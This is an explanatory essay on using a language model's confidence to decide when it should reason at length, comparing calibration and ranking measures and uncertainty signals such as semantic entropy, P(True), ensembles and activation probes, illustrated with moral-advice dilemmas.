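# Model confidence as a trigger for deliberate moral reasoning

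## What would it mean for a model's confidence to decide when it deliberates?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question directly or deliberate first. Deliberating means producing extra reasoning, usually a written chain of thought, before answering. This takes more time and computing power, and many questions do not need it. Under a proposal called confidence-gated deliberation, the system keeps the direct answer when the model is confident and deliberates when it is not. The proposal is not specific to ethics, but moral and safety questions are particularly difficult for it because people often disagree about which answers are mistakes.

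Suppose a user writes that a friend has been claiming disability benefits while working for cash, and asks whether to report it. The model's fast answer is to talk to the friend first and report only if the claims continue. The system also computes a confidence, a number meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. A rule called the gate compares this number with a threshold. If the confidence is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.75, the gate escalates the case, and the model reasons at length about how sure the user is of the facts, who bears the loss, what the law requires and what would happen to the friend. Its final answer may differ from the fast one. If the user had instead asked whether to return a lost wallet with the owner's address inside, the confidence might have been 0.97, and the system would have given the fast answer without further reasoning.

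In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the rule to 1957 work on character recognition. A selective classifier scores each case, answers when the score reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Confidence-gated deliberation uses the same design, but the model reasons further instead of abstaining. The score can come from the probabilities inside the model, a confidence the model states when asked, or the spread of its answers over repeated attempts.

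Commercial systems already switch between fast and slow answers, though not necessarily by this rule. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude judges for each request whether reasoning would help. The threshold is then inside the model, where nobody can read it directly. That matters because built-in thresholds differ a great deal. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models prediction tasks drawn from records of human decisions, such as loan approvals, and told each model how accurate a simple rule had been on similar cases. The model then either acted on its prediction or handed the case to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so when it was about 91%. An explicit gate sets the threshold outside the model, which then only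 has to supply its confidence as a number.

### The human precedent

People tend to slow down when they are unsure, and the proposal is modeled on that habit. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) looked for it in data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their model assumes that each respondent gives some weight to saving the young, saving pedestrians and so on. It uses the difference between the weighted sums for the two outcomes to calculate the probability p that the respondent will make the car swerve. Certainty is the distance of p from 0.5, so it is zero when the fitted model rates both choices as equally likely. Across 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, responses took longer where the estimated certainty was lower.

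This supports the analogy less than it might seem to. Kim and colleagues inferred certainty from respondents' choices, not from self-reports, so an "uncertain" case is one where the choice was hard to predict with their statistical model. Because respondents were unsupervised and could wander off mid-dilemma, the analysis dropped every response that took longer than 120 seconds, which may have excluded some careful deliberation as well as distraction. The dilemmas have no answer key, so the data cannot show whether slow responses were better than quick ones.

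Psychologists have since asked people directly how certain they feel about their moral judgments. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) tested native English speakers who also knew Spanish, each in one of the two languages. Participants answered moral dilemmas immediately, rated how certain they had felt on a seven-point scale (their "feeling of rightness"), and then took as long as they liked to give a final answer. In two studies, with 150 and 121 participants, people rethought for longer and changed their answers more often when their ratings were lower. Each additional point on the scale was associated with about a third lower odds of changing the answer. *Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) had already found that the feeling of rightness predicted both rethinking time and changed answers.

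People changed their answers more often when they felt unsure, so their confidence worked very much like a gate. But two findings should worry anyone who wants to copy it. In the first of Hu and colleagues' studies, reading the same dilemmas in Spanish lowered the feeling of rightness and increased reversals, though the second study reproduced neither effect. If the effects are real, the feeling depends partly on how easy the text is to read, which has nothing to do with how hard the moral question is. Vega and colleagues found that extreme judgments on either side came faster and felt more right than moderate ones, so someone with an extreme and mistaken view would feel little need to think again. Neither paper shows that people corrected mistakes when they changed their answers.

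It is unclear whether people have a gate, in the sense of a separate step that determines when to think more. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, had participants rate how serious a moral violation each of a set of pictures showed, and later pick the worse of two. The difference between the two ratings affected both the speed and the accuracy of the choice, where an accurate choice is one that agrees with the person's own earlier ratings. A standard model of decision making fitted both these choices and choices about which picture was larger. In that model, evidence builds up until it reaches a fixed boundary, and close options take longer because they supply weaker evidence. The model needs no gate to explain the extra time. A gate in a language model is a separate step, so its usefulness has to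 be shown with separate evidence.

### Calibration and ranking are different things

That evidence concerns the confidence number, which can be good in two senses that people easily run together.

One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often answers at that confidence are right. Among the answers that a calibrated model gives with confidence 0.7, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

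ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

A score of zero is perfect. The other sense is discrimination, which depends only on how the confidence scores are ordered. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

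Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model with the same confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated while giving no hint of which answers to doubt. Two imaginary models, each right on 80 questions out of 100, illustrate what this means for a gate that uses confidence to trigger deliberation. The constant model gives every answer 80% confidence, while the shifted model gives its right answers 99% and its wrong ones 95%.

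| | Constant model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | about 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gate with threshold 90% | deliberates on all 100 | accepts all 100, including 20 errors |
| Gate with threshold 97% | deliberates on all 100 | accepts the 80 right answers, deliberates on the 20 wrong ones |

No threshold rescues the constant model. Below 80% the gate accepts everything, and above 80% it accepts nothing. The shifted model looks terrible on paper, since it is 95% confident in answers that are always wrong, and yet a gate at 97% sorts its cases without a single mistake. (Its exact ECE depends on the grouping: 0.20 if the 95s and the 99s fall into separate groups, 0.18 if they share one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the measure's known faults.)

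Calibration and AUROC also diverge in real models. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) paired small, fast decision models with a slower reasoning model in the video game Doom and scored their choices against a rule-based labeller. Five of the fast models picked the right command between 54% and 60% of the time, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The two with the lowest calibration error ranked only in the middle on AUROC. When the least confident 30% of decisions went to the reasoning model, the gain over sending a random 30% rose with the fast model's AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.87 over 18 combinations of model and answer order that are not fully independent. AUROC matters more than calibration for a gate, because a threshold can't separate out errors unless confidence tends to be lower on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead call AUROC the less useful measure for deployment,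 because it ignores whether confidence values match actual accuracy.

Recalibration does not repair a bad ranking either. Rabanser and Papernot show that if a correction changes the scores but not their order, a gate that accepts a fixed share of cases will still accept the same ones. In their tests on image classification, the most common correction, temperature scaling, reduced ECE but left the shortfall from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly, so its effect on the shortfall need not be exactly zero. Averaging five independently trained networks did reorder the cases, and it reduced the shortfall most.

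### When a gate needs calibrated numbers

Ranking is enough when a developer can choose the threshold by looking at results. With a few hundred cases whose right answers are known, the developer can find that a threshold of 97% suits the shifted model, even though 97% means nothing as a probability. Ranking is also enough when the amount of computing power is fixed. If there is enough to deliberate on a fifth of all questions, the gate selects the fifth with the lowest confidence.

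Calibration starts to matter when the threshold has to come first. This happens when no checked cases exist, and also when the stakes vary from question to question, so that a threshold tuned on one kind of case is wrong for another. Suppose that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation. Accepting an answer whose chance of being right is p costs 4 × (1 − p) on average, and escalating costs 1. The two are equal at p = 0.75, which is therefore where the threshold belongs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general version, in which the best threshold is

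1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

provided that the confidence is calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. A model that runs 15 points too high, behind a gate set at 0.75, gets its answers accepted whenever their real chance of being right is 0.60 or better.

Models often overestimate their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's implicit estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no outside information about accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implicit estimate was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but on particular types of case it ranged from 38 points too low, in loan approval, to 27 points too high, in judging whether comments were toxic. Using one threshold for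 both domains would waste effort on loans and let through wrong judgments about comments.

ECE has a related weakness, because it averages over all levels of confidence while a gate uses a single threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets a target error rate for accepted answers, tunes the threshold to meet it, and measures the gap between the target and the actual error rate on test cases. That gap is more useful than ECE to a developer who wants at most 5% errors among accepted answers.

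### What low confidence can mean, and what it can miss

Even if the number is good in both senses, a low value does not show why the model's confidence is low. The usual distinction is between aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the question, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge that could in principle be filled. The fraud question has both. The aleatoric part arises because the user has not mentioned how much money is involved and because thoughtful people weigh loyalty against honesty differently. Any gap in the model's knowledge of the penalties for benefit fraud is epistemic. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense pair aleatoric uncertainty with abstaining, and epistemic uncertainty with looking things up or further training. They do not list longer reasoning, which brings in no new facts and settles no disagreement among people. The case for it has to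 be that the model often already has the relevant considerations and the fast answer fails to use them. That is plausible for a question that involves several people's interests, but low confidence alone does not distinguish such a question from one that nobody can settle.

The opposite failure is the confident error, a wrong answer whose confidence is above the threshold. The model doesn't deliberate about these answers, so better deliberation can't correct them. If 60 of a model's 100 mistakes are confident errors, deliberation can correct at most the other 40. Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, may make confident errors more common. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsens calibration even where it improves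 accuracy. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

The proposal depends on three conditions. First, the model's confidence must mostly fall below the threshold when its answer is wrong and mostly above it when its answer is right.

Confidence has to identify which moral cases need deliberation, and success on other questions does not guarantee that. Even a high AUROC over a mixture of questions can mislead. The fast model with the highest AUROC in Bailo's study scored 0.89 overall but 0.52, about chance, among situations of the same kind. Its confidence picked out the kinds of situation it handled badly but barely indicated which answers within a kind were wrong. Such a signal might mark every moral dilemma as hard without helping to choose which ones need deliberation.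 Confidence may also barely vary between dilemmas. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models show little hesitation over moral allocation dilemmas, where human indecision can be a sign that a case needs more thought.

Finally, deliberation has to repair the cases it receives. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's set-up escalation cannot go wrong, because it hands the case to the person whose preference defines the right answer. Deliberation has no such guarantee. Let q be the chance that the answer after deliberation is right, and p the chance for the fast answer. Escalating then pays only if

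q − p > cost of deliberating ÷ cost of an error

When deliberation takes little time or compute, a small improvement is enough to justify it. But the left-hand side can be zero or negative, and then deliberation isn't justified however little time or compute it takes. The gate uses only an estimate of p, so sending a case to deliberation because p is low assumes that q is higher. Testing that assumption requires comparing answers before and after deliberation on the cases the gate selects.

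## How is a language model's uncertainty measured?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that they saw her husband on a dating app. The gate uses a numerical measure of the model's uncertainty to determine whether the fast answer is good enough. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate this measure, which require different kinds of access to the model, and some add far more computation than others.

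| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | the model's output probabilities | almost none |
| Semantic entropy | the text of several replies, ideally with their probabilities | about ten replies, plus comparisons between them |
| P(True) | the output probability of one chosen word | one short extra query |
| Verbalized confidence | text only | a few extra words |
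| Ensemble disagreement | several models, or the weights of one | one run per model or copy |
| Trained probe | the model's internal activations, and labelled examples for training | almost none once trained |

Several of these signals measure how much a model's predictions vary, not how likely its answer is to be right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes the two. Researchers have no correct value for variation to compare a measurement with, so they mostly test an uncertainty signal by checking whether it is higher on wrong answers.

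### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the question comes with three lettered options: A for telling the friend, B for keeping quiet and C for asking the husband first. The model gives the letters probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The top-token probability is then 0.70, and the margin, which is the gap between the two likeliest tokens, is 0.50. Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

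H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. Here it is 1.16. Margin and entropy can rise together, even though a higher margin suggests more confidence and a higher entropy suggests less. If the probabilities were 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the margin would rise to 0.55 and the entropy to 1.18 bits.

Giving a model lettered options makes its uncertainty easy to measure but limits the advice it can choose. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that calibration on multiple-choice questions became much worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above", which even their largest model chose too rarely. This matters for moral dilemmas because the best advice may not be among the options.

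For a reply of many tokens, the usual summary is either the average token entropy or the perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of the T tokens the model wrote. A perplexity of 1 means every token was certain, and a perplexity of 2 means the average token was about as uncertain as a coin toss. Taking the T-th root corrects for length, since each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this correction assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

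Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the word that matters. If the decisive token in a reply has a probability of 0.3 and every other token has 0.9, the perplexity is 1.46 for a reply of four tokens and 1.14 for a reply of forty. The longer reply looks safer even though its advice is just as uncertain.

In free text, a model's probability is also split between different wordings of the same advice, such as "Tell her" and "She deserves to hear it from you". *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes that every paraphrase of a claim can have a low probability even when the model is certain of the claim. A gate that uses these probabilities would then trigger deliberation because the model had many ways to phrase its answer.

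The reverse error is worse for a gate, because it lets bad answers through. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model with half a billion parameters had to pick the best continuation of a text from four options, of which B was right. It answered D, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. When Mudgal sampled five answers to the same question, the model gave D, A, B, D and C. The shares of the four letters have an entropy of 1.92 bits, the highest possible for five answers with four options. Average token entropy was near zero in 32 of the study's 35 combinations of models and datasets, whether the answers were right or wrong.

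These two results are hard to reconcile if the letter is the first thing the model writes, because Mudgal reports token probabilities above 0.999, and a letter that probable should come up nearly every time. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and it is exploratory, with only 20 to 50 questions per combination.

However, a model can be nearly certain of a token even when its answer could change from one reply to the next, because a token's probability depends on the text before it. A reply to the dating-app question that opens with "She has a right to know" will almost inevitably advise telling her, while one that opens with "You could be wrong about what you saw" will almost inevitably advise keeping quiet. Token entropy at the verdict is close to zero in both replies, so measuring it there misses the uncertainty in the choice of opening sentence.

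### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures this kind of instability without treating paraphrases as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced it for factual questions, sample several whole answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups instead of over the individual wordings.

Suppose the model answers the dating-app question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Six answers recommend telling the friend, three recommend keeping quiet, and one recommends asking the husband first.

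| Advice | Replies | Share p | p × log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the friend | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Keep quiet | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Ask the husband first | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | **1.295** |

The semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 3.32 if no two did. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so a gate with a threshold of 1 bit, for example, would escalate this case.

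The formula for the best threshold requires a probability, so it does not apply directly to a value in bits. A developer would first have to use cases with known answers to measure how often the model is right at about 1.30 bits. A shortcut is to use the share of the largest group, here 0.6, as the confidence, but that share can also be miscalibrated.

The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its replies, not by the number of replies. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the ordinary entropy is 1.36 bits. Merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.47 bits. (Their own figures, 0.94 and 0.33, use natural logarithms.) In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues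 (2024) added the version that counts replies, as in the table above. They needed it for GPT-4, whose output probabilities were not available at the time. On models where they could run both versions, the results were similar.

The computation required is a serious objection to using semantic entropy in a gate. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question. If one fast answer takes 100 tokens and deliberation takes 1,000, drawing ten samples for every question uses as much computation as deliberating on every question. Mudgal sent questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model, and this used more tokens than a single small-model answer in all 35 combinations, typically about 640 per question compared with 2 to 120. The method can still be worthwhile if the alternative is to use a person's time, or if deliberation makes some answers worse.

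### Which replies mean the same thing?

The grouping step puts two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked for this with a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They joined each answer to the question, so that "Paris" could be read as a full statement, and ran the classifier in both directions. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group. In a manual check of 300 answers, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text.

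Even with those short factual answers, the method can draw distinctions that are too fine. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the exact date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The exact date implies the year but not the other way round, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and treated a consistent answer as uncertain.

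Such cases are more common in moral advice. "Tell her, because she would want to know" and "Tell her, because staying silent makes you part of the lie" give the same verdict, but neither implies the other, so a strict classifier would separate them. Suppose it splits the six replies in favor of telling into three that appeal to the friend's wishes, two that appeal to complicity, and one that recommends telling her only if the user is certain about the profile. The entropy of the same ten replies is then 2.17 bits. A lenient classifier might instead merge "ask the husband first" with "tell her" because both reject silence, which gives 0.88 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, whether the model deliberates depends only on the grouping rule.

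Another difficulty is that comparing each reply with a single member of a group assumes that if reply X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. This may not hold for advice, which often shifts by degrees, as in "tell her", "tell her gently, when you are sure", and "make sure before you even think of telling her". A classifier may accept each neighboring pair but reject the outer two. All three replies then end up in one group if the middle one comes first, but not if an outer one does, so the entropy can depend on the order of the samples.

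The conditions attached to an answer can matter more than its verdict, so grouping answers by verdict alone would be simpler but could miss important differences. "Tell her" and "tell her if you are certain" are different advice for a user who glimpsed a blurry photograph, but effectively the same advice for one who has exchanged messages with the husband. For a gate, the most sensible test of whether two answers differ is probably whether they would lead the user to act differently. No general entailment classifier measures that, though a language model with the right instructions might.

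Long replies need another step because two of them can agree on one point and differ on the next. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy separately for each claim. Doing the same for a page of moral advice would require deciding which of its claims the recommendation depends on.

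### What repeated samples miss

Ten samples may not reveal every kind of advice that a model would give. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have happened to catch. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow their methods. The starting point is an estimate of coverage, or how much of the variety the sample has revealed:

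coverage = 1 − (groups seen only once ÷ number of samples)

In the dating-app example, exactly one group appears only once in the ten replies, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. An older correction from ecology uses this estimate and raises the entropy from 1.30 to about 1.53 bits. McCabe and colleagues refined this correction by also using graded entailment scores. They took the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, their version came closer to it than the plain count or the older correction did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

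The coverage formula doesn't help when all ten replies agree, because no group appears just once and the estimated coverage is therefore perfect, even if the replies agreed by chance. If a model gives a minority verdict 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it in 35% of cases.

More samples would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Sampling shows how a model's probability is spread over possible answers. If the model has learned a common misconception in training, nearly all the probability may be on that answer, and the samples will agree. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly distinguish such consistent errors from what their method targets, which they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A model that has absorbed a one-sided view of loyalty between friends would also give consistent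 answers.

Consistent errors are common. In Mudgal's tests, the small model Gemma3-1B repeated its wrong answers so reliably that its semantic entropy stayed near zero and could not be used to identify the questions that needed the larger model. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Ma and colleagues propose an alternative based on the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. That conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They argue that the overall level of the logits, which the conversion discards, carries information because logits tend to be higher on the kind of material that the model has seen in training. When all the sampled answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is always zero, so its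 AUROC on such questions is 0.5. Their measure reached between 0.59 and 0.67 on these questions. This improvement is modest, and it is unclear how much of it would carry over to moral advice, because high logits may mean that a question is familiar, and models can give bad advice on familiar questions.

### Asking the model

A system can also ask the model to assess its own answer. In P(True), a method introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, the model first answers a question. In a second prompt, the system shows the model the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A.

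The simplest form of this, with no solved examples in the prompt, worked poorly. Typical scores stayed close to 50% and were badly calibrated. Adding twenty solved examples improved the calibration more than the ranking of right answers over wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less on long answers such as computer code. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models have trouble judging their own answers because these lie close to the line between what the model accepts and rejects, or because the model is overconfident about them.

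The solved examples pose a problem for moral questions because each must be labeled true or false. Kadavath and colleagues define truth here as what people in the wider world accept, which works for a question like who the third president of the United States was. But a developer who labels "tell her" as true in a sample dilemma builds a moral verdict into the confidence score, which then partly measures how well the answer fits that verdict.

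Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model states in words or numbers, so measuring it doesn't require output probabilities. Lin and colleagues were the first to train a model to do this with some success. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions paired with its own answers, each labelled with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". The label was based on GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. They then tested the model on new types of question, comparing its stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its answer. On questions with several right answers, the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0, against 37.4 for the answer probability (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did worse, with an error of 15.5 against 10.4.

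Lin and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of labelling by type. A model that gets most two-digit multiplications wrong might learn low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100. Its confidence would then reflect the type of question rather than the particular answer, as in Bailo's Doom study.

Developers can request a confidence in the prompt, which makes this the easiest signal to obtain from a commercial chatbot. Liang and colleagues note that the stated numbers are often too high, and they describe several remedies, such as having the model write rival answers first or using a second model's assessment. A stated confidence is just more generated text, so it may not match the model's behavior. For example, a model can output 90% confidence in telling the friend even if four out of ten samples contain different advice. Some recent methods train models specifically to make the two agree, but a consistently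 wrong model would still output high confidence.

### Disagreement between models

Ensembles compare the answers of several models. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training several neural networks separately and combining their predictions. Most work on uncertainty in deep learning at the time was Bayesian, meaning it put a probability distribution over a network's weights. The paper presented ensembles as a simpler alternative and tested them on standard prediction tasks, including image recognition.

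Training several large language models from scratch is usually too expensive, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to get varied answers. They can train several small sets of add-on weights for one model, or use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Dropout normally runs only during training. If it stays on while the model answers, each run uses a slightly different network, and researchers can use the spread of the answers as a sign of uncertainty. They have tried this on trolley problems, among other cases. Both methods require access to the model's weights. Comparing chatbots from different companies does not, but it takes one query per chatbot, or several if the developer has to estimate probabilities from repeated replies.

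An ensemble can separate two situations that look identical in the average. Suppose that four models each give a probability that the right advice is to tell the friend. In one group, every model says 50%. In the other, two models say 95% and two say 5%. Both groups average 50%, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit in both. The standard decomposition splits this total in two:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information

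Mutual information here is how much one would learn about the prediction by finding out which model made it. In the first group it is zero, because all the models give the same probabilities. Each model's entropy is 1 bit, equal to the total. In the second group each model is fairly confident. A model at 95% has an entropy of 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits, and so does a model at 5%. The remaining 0.71 bits of the total are mutual information.

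| | All four at 50% | Two at 95%, two at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of individual models | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

A gate that uses total entropy treats the groups alike, while one that uses mutual information escalates only the second. Using mutual information makes sense on the traditional reading, in which average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, which can be reduced.

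That reading is doubtful for moral questions. Two models may favor telling the friend because their training stressed honesty, and two may favor silence because theirs stressed staying out of other people's marriages. All four could have the same facts, and more facts might not make them agree, yet the mutual information would still be 0.71 bits. All four might instead sit at 50% because they lack the same fact, such as whether the couple have an open marriage. The chatbot could find this out by asking, even though the mutual information is zero. Liang and colleagues note that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up, and that several researchers reject the traditional reading for language models.

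Ensembles also fail to detect consistent errors. If all four models assign 95% probability to the same bad advice, the total entropy is only 0.29 bits and the mutual information is zero. This risk is probably greatest with dropout, because the perturbed copies all come from one trained model.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. In the commonest form it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a confidence:

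confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A probe's weights come from examples with known labels. Kadavath and colleagues built an early relative of such probes, called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the whole model, including an added output, to predict the share that were right. Because P(IK) needs only the question, a gate could use it to send a case straight to deliberation before the model produces a fast answer.

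Probes detect popular misconceptions better than signals that depend on the model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 11 models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such misconceptions. On four of these models, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.94, while P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. Activations seem able to distinguish a misconception from the truth even where the output probabilities favor the misconception. On ordinary factual questions, however, the advantage over P(True) largely disappeared. The study tested the probes on answers supplied by the dataset, so it remains open how well they would work on answers that a model writes itself.

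Liang and colleagues compared the stages of a model's computation more directly. They trained classifiers to predict correctness from the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added information from the token probabilities and the activations. On trivia questions with one 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.871 with meanings alone to 0.884 with token probabilities and 0.908 with activations. The gains were generally small and almost vanished on multiple-choice questions, but the activations helped most with confident errors.

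A developer with access to the activations can thus replace repeated sampling with a single run, but must collect labels to train the probe. One variant avoids the labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues point out that such a probe takes little compute but, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model makes consistently.

Probes typically fail by transferring poorly from one kind of question to another. In the study by Cho and colleagues, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the larger models, all of which were also instruction-tuned. On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to receive higher confidence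 than right ones. If a probe trained on factual questions behaved this way on moral advice, the gate would escalate mostly good answers and let most of the bad ones through.

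## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Confidence can trigger deliberation in the right cases only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Researchers mostly test this on questions with an answer key, where they can count the mistakes.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also studied P(IK), a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question. P(IK) rose when they added a relevant source text to the prompt or hints to a mathematical word problem, so it must reflect more than the question's topic. On new kinds of task, however, it predicted success less well and was poorly calibrated. Moral advice would be a new kind of task for almost any signal that developers have tuned on trivia.

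### How well calibrated are recent models?

Later models are usually too confident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within a set margin of the truth. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2%, while the real chance, calculated from US life tables, was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%.

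People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder, so a threshold tuned on easy questions will let through too many wrong answers on hard ones. The five reasoning models in the study did better than the rest. On the lifespan task, their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real chance of being right, against 0.48 for the other six.

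Models also differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) compared the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A model can improve its Brier score through better calibration or by getting more answers right.

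A quarter of those questions were unanswerable without direct knowledge of an object or event, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these, so they could tell that they were guessing. This is self-knowledge, but it only requires recognizing a type of question, and a gate also has to detect mistakes among questions of the same type.

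*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose, and the most confident answers were right more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the same doubt applies to it. Average accuracy ranged from 94% in the human sciences to 63% in mathematics, so confidence that depended only on the subject would produce some of this pattern.

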